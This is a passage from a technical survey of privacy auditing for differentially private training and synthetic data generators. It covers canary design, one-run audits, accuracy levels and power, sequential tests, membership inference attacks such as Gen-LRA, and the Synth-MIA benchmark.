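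The ceiling matters because developers often claim large values of ε. Steinke and colleagues audited image classifiers trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each record's influence on each training step and then adds noise. The training data came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With 5,000 canaries, even a flawless attack could not have shown an ε above about 7.4. For models with proved limits of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5.

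These figures come from a very powerful attacker, who saw the model after every step and could insert artificial updates directly into training. They are also slightly too high for their stated confidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. Choosing the number of guesses on separate data would avoid this. The audit did little harm to the model's accuracy, which was 76% at ε = 8, compared with 78% without canaries.

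The number of guesses matters because most canaries leave only faint traces. In a simulation by Steinke and colleagues, the attacker sees a noisy number for each of 100,000 canaries, with the noise set so that the exact trade-off curve is Gaussian with μ = 1. An attacker who guesses about every canary is right 69% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.8. If the attacker guesses about only the 1,510 canaries with the most extreme numbers, 1,439 of the guesses (95%) are right, and the lower bound on ε rises to 2.68. With still fewer guesses, the allowance for luck would grow faster than the accuracy.

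But 2.68 is still well below the mechanism's true ε, which is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. Part of the gap comes from the correction for δ. A mechanism could in principle concentrate its whole δ allowance in one run out of 20, exposing many canaries at once, and a test at 95% confidence has to allow for that. Steinke and colleagues construct such a mechanism, which they regard as pathological, but they know of no general way to rule it out.

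### Testing a whole curve

The rest of the gap arises because the pair ε = 4.38 and δ = 0.00001 matches the Gaussian curve only at an FPR of about one in two million, which is too low to observe with 100,000 canaries. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the entire trade-off function f.

Their test uses the same game, with m canaries and at most r guesses. Let p_i be the probability that exactly i guesses are correct. For any set of scores T, they prove that

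Σ (i/m) · p_i ≤ 1 − f( Σ ((r − i + 1)/m) · p_(i−1) ),

where both sums run over the values of i in T. To see where this comes from, pick a canary at random. The left side is the probability that the attacker guesses this canary correctly and finishes with a score in T. The sum inside f is the probability that the attacker guesses it wrongly and finishes one short of a score in T. Only the canary's own coin separates the two situations, since reversing it would turn the wrong guess into a right one and raise the score by one. They are therefore like a true positive and a false positive in a test for that canary, and f limits how probable one can be given the other.

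The auditor then argues by contradiction. Suppose the attack got c guesses right, and suppose it would get c or more right over 5% of the time against a mechanism that satisfies f. The inequality then implies at least some higher probability of getting c − 1 or more right, a higher one still for c − 2 or more, and so on down to zero. If these implied probabilities add up to more than 1, a score of c or more must have at most a 5% chance under f, and the auditor rejects the hypothesis.

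Mahloujifar and colleagues tried this on simulated Gaussian mechanisms with four noise levels and between 100 and 10 million canaries, assuming an attacker who matches the average performance of the best possible one. Their empirical ε was closer to the true value than the binomial test's bound. It also kept improving as they added canaries, while the binomial bound eventually got worse because of the correction for δ. Their method also beat the binomial test on CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD, using 5,000 canaries and the same powerful attacker, though a gap remained between their results and the proved limits.

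The results are not fully comparable, because the new test has to choose from a family of curves, and these results assume that the mechanism's curve is Gaussian or closely related to a Gaussian. If we assume for simplicity that the guesses in the earlier example are independent, the best attacker under a Gaussian curve guesses each canary correctly with probability Φ(μ/2), so 75 correct guesses out of 100 are enough to reject every μ below about 0.87. With δ = 0.00001, a Gaussian mechanism with that μ has an ε of about 3.7, more than five times the earlier bound of 0.70. But randomised response with ε = 1 would produce 75 or more correct guesses in 38% of audits, so 3.7 is a lower bound on ε only if the Gaussian assumption is right. That assumption is reasonable for a mechanism that adds Gaussian noise, but harder to justify for a generator with no privacy mechanism.

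### When one run can be enough

Keinan and colleagues asked how close a one-run audit could come to the true ε with an ideal attack and unlimited canaries. They found three obstacles, and for each they give a simple mechanism that has no finite ε but that a one-run audit can barely tell from a private one:

- A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record exposes that person completely. An auditor who has to guess about many canaries, however, has no information about nearly all of them.
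- A mechanism that occasionally publishes everything and otherwise publishes nothing, like the generator that fails once in 50 runs, will usually look harmless in the single run that the auditor sees.
- A mechanism might publish only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew every coin but one could work out the last, and differential privacy protects against exactly that person. An auditor who knows none of the coins can do no better than chance.

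The last obstacle, interference, is the most troublesome of the three for DP-SGD. Keinan and colleagues prove that when δ = 0, a one-run audit can reach the true ε if and only if the output exposes an ever-growing number of canaries almost as fully as ε allows. A mechanism that processes each record separately meets this condition, but one that blends records together may not. A generator that learns general patterns from thousands of patients blends their records extensively.

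Xiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating each canary's coin as a bit sent through a noisy channel. They argue that an audit with n canaries needs at least n independent sources of noise. If the hospital publishes one noisy average, it has drawn noise only once, and using 100 canaries does not compensate for that. If it publishes 1,000 noisy totals and each canary affects a different one, the guesses are independent and one run can replace 1,000. In simulations of this kind, their test based on the whole trade-off curve gave almost exactly the true ε for Gaussian noise, and for randomised response it needed about a tenth as many canaries as the binomial test.

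Their test also caught a real mistake in a variant of DP-SGD. The developers had divided each record's contribution by the batch size before capping it instead of afterwards, so the noise was far too small. The new test detected the error at every privacy level tried, while the binomial test missed it when the claimed ε was large.

Accepting some interference between canaries can improve an audit, although Xiang and colleagues conclude that auditors should always avoid it. In Keinan and colleagues' simulation of DP-SGD with ε = 2 and a model of 1,000 parameters, the average lower bound was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. Interference made a typical canary harder to guess, but the attacker could find 100 clearer cases among the 8,000 canaries. Beyond a certain point, adding more canaries lowered the bound again.

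Keinan and colleagues also propose an adaptive audit, which tells the attacker the true answer after each guess. The attacker can then subtract the effects of the canaries already revealed before guessing the next, and they prove that the resulting bound is still valid. In a simplified version of DP-SGD with a single training step, the adaptive audit kept improving as canaries were added, while the ordinary one got worse beyond five canaries per parameter. Nobody has shown how much the adaptive audit would help with a realistic model.

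Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, claim to have closed the gap for mechanisms in general. They observe that if an attacker abstains on all but its most confident 1,000 guesses out of a million, those guesses should be unusually accurate even when the mechanism is sound, so the test should compare them with the top 1,000 guesses that the hypothesis would allow. In their simulations, this comparison recovers nearly the true ε for Gaussian noise, with or without randomly dropping some records, and on DP-SGD it gives higher bounds than the earlier tests.

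The test relies on a theorem that does not hold for every mechanism. According to the theorem, no mechanism satisfying f can give an attacker a better chance of a high score than separate, independent leaks of each coin would. The generator that sometimes exposes everything is a counterexample. If it does so in one run out of ten, it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. With 100 canaries, the test would reject this true hypothesis every time the exposure occurred. That is at least 10% of the time, twice the 5% that 95% confidence permits. The simulations support the method when each canary has its own noise. The slower tests are safer for a generator that might leak many records together.

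### Choosing better canaries

A better statistical test doesn't help if the canaries have no detectable effect on the model. The hospital can use real patients as canaries or invent them. Differential privacy covers every possible record, so an invented patient with a very unusual record is a fair test of the claim. Auditors of image models have used mislabelled photographs and blank images as canaries. But high scores on such canaries are weak evidence of how exposed an ordinary patient is.

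The strongest one-run results come from canaries that are artificial model updates rather than records. In the CIFAR-10 audits, each canary updated a single parameter that no other canary used, so the canaries could not interfere with one another. A hospital can use this method only if it controls the training code, and an outsider cannot use it. When Steinke and colleagues used ordinary images and looked only at the final model, the bounds were much weaker. The bounds fell further as the researchers added other training data, and using more canaries did not reliably help, perhaps because the model could not memorise them all.

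Some records are easier to learn than others, so a low error may mean only that the record is typical. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, trained a second model on holdout images to predict what score each canary would get if the audited model had never seen it, then compared the canary's actual score with that prediction. With 5,000 canaries, half of them included among the 47,500 training images, this raised the binomial test's average bound from 0.16 to 0.21. The gains were sometimes larger with smaller training sets, but no average bound exceeded about 0.5. These are the best results over many different numbers of guesses, which biases them upward. The whole-curve test had no consistent advantage over the binomial test here, so its success with the more powerful attacker may not carry over to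 a hospital that releases only a finished model.

Canaries also have to differ from one another. Suppose the hospital invents two nearly identical patients with the same very rare cancer, and the coin flips put one in the training data and leave the other out. Training the generator on the first patient will probably shift the second patient's score in the same way, and the attack will label both as members. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, look for canaries that avoid this problem. They estimate how much each training record affects its own score and the scores of the others. They select records that affect their own scores much more than the others' scores, then adjust them to be easier to detect and less alike in the model's internal representation.

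For two canaries in ordinary linear regression, interference disappears when the canaries are perpendicular, in a sense that accounts for how the rest of the data varies. This result guided the design of canaries for neural networks, where no such exact result is available. On three standard image datasets, the new canaries revealed more leakage than those from earlier methods and took up to 100 times less computation to design. This reduction matters because some earlier methods retrained the model every time they adjusted the canaries, which used up much of the computation the auditor had saved by training only once.

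## What the accuracy level of an audit promises

The audits described so far mostly work at 95% confidence, which means that they fail a mechanism that deserves to pass at most 5% of the time. This confidence level doesn't limit how often they pass a mechanism that deserves to fail, so passing an audit doesn't mean that a mechanism is 95% likely to be private.

### The definition

Mahloujifar and colleagues call an audit ψ-accurate for a hypothesis f if, for every mechanism M that satisfies f,

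Pr[the audit accepts M] ≥ ψ.

The probability covers everything that would vary if the hospital repeated the game with the same mechanism. That includes the coin tosses that decide which canaries go into the training data, the randomness in training and generation, and any randomness in the attack. The inequality has to hold for every mechanism that satisfies f, because the auditor doesn't know which one it is testing.

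Rejecting a mechanism that satisfies f is a type I error, and an audit with accuracy level ψ makes this error with probability at most 1 − ψ. With ψ = 0.95, a hospital whose generator satisfies f has at most a 1 in 20 chance of failing the audit. The accuracy level therefore protects the releaser of a private mechanism from a false alarm, but it gives the patients no guarantee.

For most sound mechanisms, the risk of a false alarm is far below 5%. Suppose the hospital tests ε = 1 (with δ = 0) using 100 guesses. At ψ = 0.95, the auditor rejects if 81 or more guesses are correct. Randomised response with ε = 1, the worst case, reaches that score 4.4% of the time. A generator that leaks nothing reaches it less than once in a billion audits.

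Mahloujifar and colleagues treat "satisfies the hypothesis" as the positive result, so they call a wrongful rejection a false negative. Many statisticians would call it a false positive, but that term already means an attacker labelling a non-member as a member in this setting. Calling a wrongful rejection a "Type I error" avoids the ambiguity.

### An audit that always accepts

An audit that ignores the data and accepts everything is 1-accurate, the highest score possible, because it accepts every sound mechanism with probability 1. It would also accept a generator that published the hospital's patient list. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a correct audit allows an algorithm like this, and they add other requirements to exclude it. One is tightness, which means the audit's estimate should not fall below the true privacy parameters.

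An audit that rejects 5% of mechanisms at random is 0.95-accurate, but its power is only 5%. A rejection by a ψ-accurate audit is therefore evidence of a violation only if the audit's power exceeds 1 − ψ.

A real audit can be as uninformative as the always-accept audit. If a hospital tests a claim of ε = 4 with only 100 canaries, which is too few for any attack to refute it, the audit will in effect always accept the claim, even though the hospital could report a genuine attack and a respectable accuracy level.

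Ideally, the definition would also guarantee that an audit rejects bad mechanisms, but Mahloujifar and colleagues say that running attacks can only provide a guarantee for mechanisms that satisfy f. For those, the auditor can calculate how rarely any attack would produce results bad enough to reject the mechanism. If a mechanism violates f, the auditor may have tried the wrong attack, or the violation may be too small to detect with any practical number of guesses. Guaranteeing rejection would require mathematical analysis of the mechanism. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore ask for a proven limit on how often an audit rejects mechanisms that satisfy f, but only for experimental evidence that it frequently rejects mechanisms that are not private.

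### Runs and records

Ward and colleagues restate the definition for generators of synthetic tables, but the probability in their formula is over records x, rather than over runs of the game as in the original. Their evaluation also takes a single record as input instead of everything observed in a run.

The difference matters if the hospital takes the formula literally. Suppose a sound generator publishes 1,000 records, and each has an independent 95% chance of passing a check. If one failed record is enough to reject the generator, it will almost never pass, because 0.95 to the power of 1,000 is practically zero. If the hospital instead tolerates some failures, the 95% describes how many records look safe rather than how often the audit reaches the wrong verdict.

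Records from the same run also share a model. An average pass rate of 95% could mean that 5% of records fail in every run, or that all records fail in one run out of 20. Checking more records from a single run cannot distinguish these cases. The simplest fix is to let x stand for all the guesses and true answers from one run, which makes the two definitions agree. This reading also fits the sentence that introduces the formula, where Ward and colleagues describe ψ as the minimum probability of correctly accepting the hypothesis.

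### Attack accuracy and confidence in a lower bound

In the earlier example, the auditor observed that the hospital's attack got 75 of 100 guesses right, an accuracy of 75%. The auditor chose the audit's accuracy level of 95%. A bad attack lowers an audit's power but not its accuracy level ψ, so the audit would still have been 0.95-accurate if the attack had got only 50 guesses right.

The audit also showed, at 95% confidence, that ε was at least 0.70. Steinke and colleagues define this confidence level as the minimum probability that the auditor's lower bound is at or below the true ε. The bound is the largest ε that a test at ψ = 0.95 rejects, so the confidence level equals ψ, as long as any result that rejects one value of ε also rejects every smaller one. But ψ applies to a verdict on a hypothesis stated in advance, while the confidence level applies to a number calculated from the results,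 and neither gives an upper limit on ε.

Steinke and colleagues say their audit gives a "frequentist guarantee, rather than a Bayesian guarantee". It describes how often the procedure would go wrong over many repetitions, not how strongly anyone should believe the result of one audit. To say how likely an accepted mechanism is to be private, we also need to know the audit's power and how common violations are.

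### One thousand mechanisms

Suppose that auditors test 1,000 mechanisms at ψ = 0.95, and that 500 of them violate the hypothesis. Here are the expected results for a weak audit and a strong one, if each wrongly rejects exactly 5% of sound mechanisms:

| | Power 0.3 | Power 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound mechanisms accepted | 475 | 475 |
| Sound mechanisms rejected | 25 | 25 |
| Violating mechanisms accepted | 350 | 50 |
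| Violating mechanisms rejected | 150 | 450 |
| Share of accepted mechanisms in violation | 42% | 10% |

Both audits have the same accuracy level, but a mechanism accepted by the weak one is more than four times as likely to be in violation. In general, if a share π of mechanisms violates the hypothesis, the share of accepted mechanisms in violation is

π(1 − power) / [π(1 − power) + (1 − π)ψ].

Raising ψ barely changes this share. Even if the weak audit reached ψ = 0.99 without losing power, the share would fall only from 42% to 41%.

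Nobody knows the right value of π, and it depends on the hypothesis. Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations when they audited 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy, including several popular ones. This shows that a hospital should not assume its software is correct, although it doesn't show what share of mechanisms is faulty, since one library can contain many. Annamalai and colleagues cite manual reviews that found most implementations of the sparse vector technique, a standard method for answering a long series of queries, were not differentially private at all.

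If only 100 of the 1,000 mechanisms were in violation, the weak audit would accept 70 of them along with 855 sound ones, so 7.6% of accepted mechanisms would be in violation, only slightly below the 10% before the audit. The audit would also reject 45 sound mechanisms and 30 bad ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms. An organisation that fails such an audit should therefore investigate before concluding that its mechanism is in violation.

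For simplicity, the example gives each audit a single power. In practice, an audit detects large violations more easily than small ones. Many of the violating mechanisms it accepts will therefore exceed the bound only slightly, but others may leak badly in ways that the attack cannot detect.

### Choosing the level

The usual choice of 95% is a convention. Mahloujifar and colleagues use it as their default, and Steinke and colleagues compare it to the use of p < 0.05 in science. In *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) note that researchers in the empirical sciences typically fix the type I error rate first and then aim for high power, for example 80%.

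Researchers who look for bugs sometimes use much stricter levels. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a published method for training neural networks. The method's developers claimed ε = 0.21. The auditors trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. Their attack flagged the image in 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. These counts gave a lower bound on ε of 2.79, with a probability of error below one in a billion. The developers accepted the finding. The cause was a programming mistake that made the noise far too small.

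Such a strict level is reasonable for a public accusation, and here the violation was so large that the researchers could afford it. By their own estimate, 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence. But when the violation is smaller or the data are limited, a strict level can make an audit useless. The following table again uses 100 guesses to test ε = 1. The last two columns give the power against randomised response with a higher ε:

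| ψ | Correct guesses needed to reject | Worst-case false alarm rate | Power if ε = 1.5 | Power if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 78 | 16% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 81 | 4.4% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 84 | 0.7% | 33% | 92% |
| 0.99999 | 91 | 0.0008% | 0.8% | 23% |

Other mechanisms with the same ε would be harder to catch, because randomised response gives this test as many correct guesses as ε allows.

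A mechanism can pass an audit more easily at 99.999% confidence than at 95%, so passing at the higher level is weaker evidence that the privacy claim holds. Suppose half the mechanisms are randomised response with ε = 1 and half with ε = 1.5. At ψ = 0.95, 28% of the accepted mechanisms would violate the ε = 1 hypothesis. At ψ = 0.99999, nearly 50% would, which is hardly better than accepting every mechanism. Annamalai and colleagues get this backwards in one passage, where they write that if an auditor fails to refute a claim, clients can be assured that it holds at the chosen level of confidence.

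A hospital has no particular reason to follow the scientific convention. If a false alarm only delays publication while engineers add more noise, but a missed violation exposes cancer patients, ψ = 0.80 might be a better choice. The audit could then reject up to one in five sound generators. Even at that level, the burden of proof stays on whoever claims that the generator leaks.

The hospital can also gain power without lowering ψ, for example by using the exact binomial cutoff rather than a looser approximation. Amin and colleagues note that an auditor can replace the exact cutoff with a simpler one from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to stray from its average. The simpler cutoff still keeps the type I error rate below 5%, but in the example it raises the score needed to reject from 81 to 86. Power against ε = 1.5 then falls from 64% to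 17% on the same data.

The other way is to collect more data. With 1,000 guesses, even an audit at ψ = 0.99999 would detect ε = 1.5 more than 95% of the time. Kutta and colleagues calculate that detecting a violation half as large takes about four times as many samples.

### Stopping early

An auditor who does not know the size of the violation in advance may start with a small sample and add to it until the answer is clear. Repeating a standard test as the sample grows, without correcting for the repetition, lowers the audit's accuracy below its stated level. Kutta and colleagues simulated an analyst who repeats a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation and stops at the first rejection. Although the null hypothesis was true, the analyst had rejected it in about 24% of simulations after 200 observations, and would eventually reject it every time. An audit run this way would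 have a stated accuracy level of ψ = 0.95 but an actual level of 0.76 or less. Trying many attacks and reporting only the most successful one can have a similar effect.

Sequential audits solve the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Kutta and colleagues compare the attack's running error rates with a boundary that random fluctuations would cross only 5% of the time, however long the audit continues. The method in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) also controls the type I error rate while the auditor keeps collecting data. Both methods can stop early if a mechanism leaks badly, which saves a lot of computation if each observation requires a new training run.

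Kutta and colleagues prove that their audit will eventually detect a violation with probability 1 if the chosen attack's error rates on the chosen pair of datasets break the claimed bound. This does not fully supply the guarantee that ψ-accuracy lacks, because the audit could run forever without finding a violation that only another attack would reveal.

### Measuring power with known leaks

An auditor cannot calculate an audit's power against every possible violation, but can measure it against particular ones by running the same audit on mechanisms known to leak and counting how often it rejects them.

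Kutta and colleagues test an audit by making false privacy claims about sound mechanisms. They generate data from a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, then audit it against claims of μ = 0.5, a strong violation, and μ = 0.8, a subtle one. They also audit the true claim of μ = 1 to check the false alarm rate, and repeat each audit 1,000 times. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports detection rates for several mechanisms known not to be private. Its test caught violations more often than an existing test did, with far fewer samples. For synthetic text, Amin and colleagues used language models that had rewritten private records or trained on them without privacy protection. Their tests detected leakage from these models, and their results for differentially private generators were consistent with the proved guarantees.

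The hospital could do something similar by sabotaging its own generator. Suppose it invents 10,000 canaries, includes about half of them in the training data, and adds a final step that publishes an exact copy of each included canary with some small probability. The attack labels a canary a member if an exact copy appears and otherwise abstains. If copies never appear by chance, every guess is correct, and the auditor needs ten guesses to reject ε = 1 at ψ = 0.95.

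| Chance of copying each included canary | Expected copies | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 3% |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 54% |
| 1 in 250 | 20 | over 99% |

The hospital can say that its audit would almost certainly have caught a generator that copied one record in 250, but would probably have missed one that copied one in 1,000. This is much more informative than the accuracy level alone. With a less clear-cut attack, the hospital would have to estimate the power by repeating the audit on sabotaged output. If the audit rejected in all 20 independent trials, the hospital could be 95% confident that the power against that leak was at least 86%.

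A successful check covers only the kind of leak the auditor planted. The hospital's attack would detect copied records but not a mechanism like the one Keinan and colleagues describe, which reveals only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues chose their mislabelled image from 25 candidates after a preliminary experiment, and they note that failing to expose the bug with it would not have confirmed that the method was private.

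Real attackers may also know more than the auditor's attack can use. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies a mechanism that publishes a noisy average of n records. It proves that an attacker may need on the order of n + n²ρ² reference records to do about as well as one who knows the population perfectly, where ρ measures how much error the noise adds. With 10,000 training records and ρ = 0.1, that is roughly a million reference records, ignoring constant factors. Current attacks are designed for a number of reference records proportional to n and typically use them only to set the threshold. An audit based on such an attack could have little power against leaks that an insurer with millions of files could exploit.

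An auditor who can read the source code can find some violations another way. Cebere and colleagues built a tool that runs a program on one dataset, records the output of each noise-adding step, and then replays those outputs while running the program on a neighbouring dataset. Any part of the program that is not supposed to depend on the private data should behave identically in both runs, so a difference reveals a bug without a statistical test. The tool also checks whether changing one record alters the input to a noise-adding step by more than the developers allowed. It can catch mistakes that an attack on the final output would need an impractical number of runs to detect. But it needs the program to have distinct noise-adding steps, so it is little help with a generator that was never designed to be differentially private.

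## Empirical privacy and the choice among many attacks

Each audit described so far tests one hypothesis. Organisations usually also want a number, so that they can compare two generators or follow one from year to year. The usual choice is empirical privacy, which an auditor finds by testing a family of hypotheses on the same guesses and reporting the strongest one that is not rejected.

### From verdicts to a number

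In the definition from Mahloujifar and colleagues, the auditor chooses a family of trade-off functions, plays the game once, and tests every curve in the family on the results. Among the accepted curves, the auditor keeps those that no other accepted curve beats. For any chosen δ, the empirical ε is then

ε(δ) = min_f ln( max_x (1 − f(x) − δ) / x ),

where the minimum runs over the curves kept and the maximum over every FPR x above 0. For a single curve, 1 − f(x) is the highest TPR allowed at x, so the fraction is the multiplier e^ε needed to cover that point. The largest such multiplier covers the whole curve. The published formula leaves out the logarithm and so, taken literally, returns e^ε instead of ε.

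In practice, the family is usually a series of increasingly strict hypotheses, which the auditor tests in order until one fails. If their curves cross, several hypotheses can tie for strongest, and taking the minimum selects the one that gives the lowest ε at the chosen δ.

The empirical ε depends heavily on the choice of family. When the hospital's attack got 75 of 100 guesses right, the family of pure ε hypotheses (those with δ = 0) gave an empirical ε of 0.70. The Gaussian family gave about 3.7 at δ = 0.00001, and the same Gaussian curve gives about 1.9 at δ = 0.01. If the hospital combined the two families, the empirical ε at δ = 0.00001 would be 0.70 again, because adding curves to a family can lower the empirical ε but never raise it. Choosing a narrow family therefore means making an assumption about the mechanism. Mahloujifar and colleagues advise choosing the family to match the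 expected privacy curve. Their example is a privately trained model whose intermediate versions stay secret. Many researchers believe such a model behaves like a Gaussian mechanism, though this may be impossible to prove.

Empirical privacy also varies from one audit to the next. Suppose the hospital's attack is right 75% of the time in the long run and the mechanism is randomised response, so its true ε is 1.10. In about four audits out of five, the attack will get between 70 and 80 guesses right out of 100. A score of 70 gives an empirical ε of 0.47, and a score of 80 gives 0.96. Two hospitals with identical generators could easily report empirical ε values that differ by a factor of two.

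### The most favourable value the data allow

An audit rejects the hypothesis that a model is ε-differentially private for values of ε below some threshold, and accepts it for values above it. Empirical ε is this threshold, so it is also the lower confidence bound on ε. At 95% confidence, it exceeds the true ε in at most 5% of audits.

The auditor can test hundreds of values of ε without correcting for multiple tests. The lower bound can be too high only if the audit rejects the true value, so testing other values adds no chance of error.

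"Empirical privacy" is the lowest ε that the data have not ruled out. Despite its name, it does not measure how private the generator is, because the same data are also compatible with higher values. Seventy-five correct guesses, for example, are compatible with an ε of 0.70, 4 or 40.

Since every attack yields a lower bound, the highest bound is the most informative, and auditors have good reason to try many attacks. Ward and colleagues build *Synth-MIA* around this idea. The software runs a collection of attacks and reports the worst result. Their formula for what they call the "effective epsilon level" is

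sup_A TPR_A(τ), subject to FPR_A(τ) ≤ δ,

the highest TPR that any attack A reaches at a threshold τ that keeps its FPR at or below δ. Despite its name, this quantity is a TPR and can never exceed 1. The δ in the formula is a cap on the FPR, unrelated to the δ of differential privacy. For the invented attack with a TPR of 4% at an FPR of 1%, the formula gives 0.04, while the ratio of the two rates corresponds to an ε of 1.39. A hospital should not compare the first number with a differential privacy guarantee.

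Ward and colleagues also say that the worst result bounds leakage exactly if the attacker can use only attacks from the auditor's collection. That would be true of the attacks' real success rates, but an audit only estimates those rates from a limited number of records. An attacker could also combine several attacks into a better one.

### Distances, densities and influence

Attacks on synthetic tables look for several different signs of copying. The simplest is a short distance from the target record to its nearest synthetic neighbour. To allow for patients who are merely ordinary, a refined version also considers the distance to the nearest reference record. If the nearest synthetic patient is much closer than the nearest reference patient, that is suspicious. (The formula in *Synth-MIA* subtracts both distances. For the comparison to work, it should add the second.)

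Chourasia, Zhao and Javaid (2025), in *One-Run Privacy Auditing for Structured Generative and Foundation Models*, use distances to compute a lower bound on ε. They place 100 audit records at random in a 60-dimensional cube, train the generator on them, and add up each record's distance to its nearest neighbour among 1,000 synthetic records. A generator that satisfies a given ε can only rarely make this total very small. An audit based on membership guesses can show an ε of only 12.7 even if all of a million guesses are correct. This method can show a higher ε because a synthetic record can reveal an entire training record, not just whether that record was used. The lower bounds ranged from 0 for CTGAN, a widely used generator, to 57.5 for Tabula, which is based on a language model. But they trained the generators on the audit records alone, for up to 2,000 passes through the data, so the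 bounds do not carry over to a generator trained on thousands of real patients, which is a different mechanism.

Other attacks compare densities. DOMIAS, for example, estimates the density of synthetic records around the target and divides it by the density of reference records there. If synthetic patients are three times as common as reference patients around the applicant, her score is 3. Some attacks approximate the same ratio by training a classifier to tell synthetic records from reference ones, or by counting how many of the target's nearest neighbours come from each set.

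The third kind of signal is influence. In *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, Ward and colleagues propose an attack called Gen-LRA. It fits a density estimate to the reference records, adds the target to them, and fits the estimate again. The score is the amount by which the addition makes the k synthetic records nearest the target more probable. With m reference records, and an estimate p_R that places a small bump K of fixed width on each, the score is approximately

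(1/(m + 1)) · Σ [ K(s − x) / p_R(s) − 1 ],

where x is the target and s runs over those k synthetic records. A synthetic record raises the score most when it is close to the target and in a region where the population has few records. A generator that had never seen the applicant would have little reason to put records there.

A simulation in the same paper shows why no signal is always best. Half of the synthetic records were noisy copies of 500 training records with 40 columns, and the rest were fresh draws from the population. When the copies were nearly exact, the nearest-record, density-ratio and influence (Gen-LRA) attacks all reached an AUC of about 0.69, provided that Gen-LRA used only one neighbour. With moderate noise, the first two did much worse, but Gen-LRA with ten neighbours still worked because it combined weak evidence from several imperfect copies. With heavy noise, no attack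 worked. The best attack therefore depends on how the generator memorises, which an auditor may not know.

Even together, these attacks miss some leaks. Generators based on language models write each row as a string of text and can memorise sequences of digits. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) describes an attack on those sequences that classified membership almost perfectly for some leading generators. A hospital that ran every earlier attack and kept the worst result could have missed this leak.

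### The Synth-MIA benchmark

Ward and colleagues applied their worst-of-many approach to 48 public datasets and nine kinds of generator. They trained each generator on 80% of the rows and divided the rest equally between non-members and reference records. They repeated this with five random seeds and kept the best attack's result each time. The averages were as follows:

| Generator | Type | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | Training records closer to synthetic than to reference data |
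|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer | Transformer | 0.594 | 7.2% | 22.4% | 77.4% |
| TabSyn | Diffusion | 0.569 | 5.8% | 18.6% | 75.8% |
| ARF | Random forest | 0.564 | 4.8% | 17.5% | 76.5% |
| TVAE | Autoencoder | 0.551 | 4.4% | 16.6% | 75.8% |
| Tab-DDPM | Diffusion | 0.548 | 3.9% | 15.6% | 75.2% |
| AdsGAN | Adversarial | 0.546 | 4.1% | 15.4% | 75.1% |
| CTGAN | Adversarial | 0.544 | 3.9% | 15.4% | 75.2% |
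| N-Flow | Normalizing flow | 0.538 | 3.7% | 14.6% | 75.4% |
| PATE-GAN, ε = 1 | Adversarial, differentially private | 0.536 | 3.8% | 14.8% | 74.2% |

RealTabFormer and TabSyn generally produced the most realistic data and also leaked the most. Publishing two or three times as many synthetic rows made only a small difference.

The lower half of the table is harder to interpret, because the best of several useless attacks will usually score above chance. If ten attacks had no information and were independent, the highest AUC would average about 0.56 on a dataset of 540 rows, 0.53 on one of 2,000 rows and 0.52 on the largest ones. Real attacks are correlated, which reduces the effect, but much of the apparent leakage from N-Flow and PATE-GAN could still be luck. The same problem affects the finding that generators trained on less data leak more (a correlation of −0.24 between training size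 and the highest AUC). Small datasets also had fewer non-members, so their highest AUC would tend to be larger even without leakage.

No attack was consistently the strongest. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 25.4% of the synthetic datasets, and each of the other attacks was best on some. In the later benchmark from the Gen-LRA paper, Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6% of 1,525 synthetic datasets. An auditor who relied on Gen-LRA alone would therefore have missed the strongest attack on most datasets, even in tests run by its developers.

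The last column of the table is the metric that developers of synthetic data most often use to check privacy. Its correlation with the highest AUC was only 0.225, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that AUC. TabSyn and TVAE have identical values on the metric, although the attacks found about a third more of TabSyn's members than of TVAE's at an FPR of 1%. Ward and colleagues recommend replacing the metric with attacks.

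That seems sensible, but the comparison may put the metric at a slight disadvantage. The researchers interpret a value of 50% as a sign of privacy, which makes sense if the synthetic and reference sets are equally large. Here, the synthetic set had about eight times as many rows. Unless the researchers equalised the sizes first, a table of fresh records would have supplied the nearest neighbour about 89% of the time. Noise in the highest AUC would also weaken any correlation between it and the metric.

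### Thirteen chances of a false alarm

Keeping the worst result is a good way to look for leaks, but it undermines the statistical test. Suppose that a hospital's generator satisfies its privacy hypothesis exactly, and that the auditor runs 13 attacks, the number in the *Synth-MIA* library, testing each at the 5% level. If the tests were independent and each had a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, at least one would raise a false alarm with probability

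1 − 0.95^13 = 49%.

The audit's confidence level would be 0.51 instead of the stated 0.95 because the auditor tests the true value of ε 13 times. Testing many values of ε did not cause this problem because the auditor tested the true value only once.

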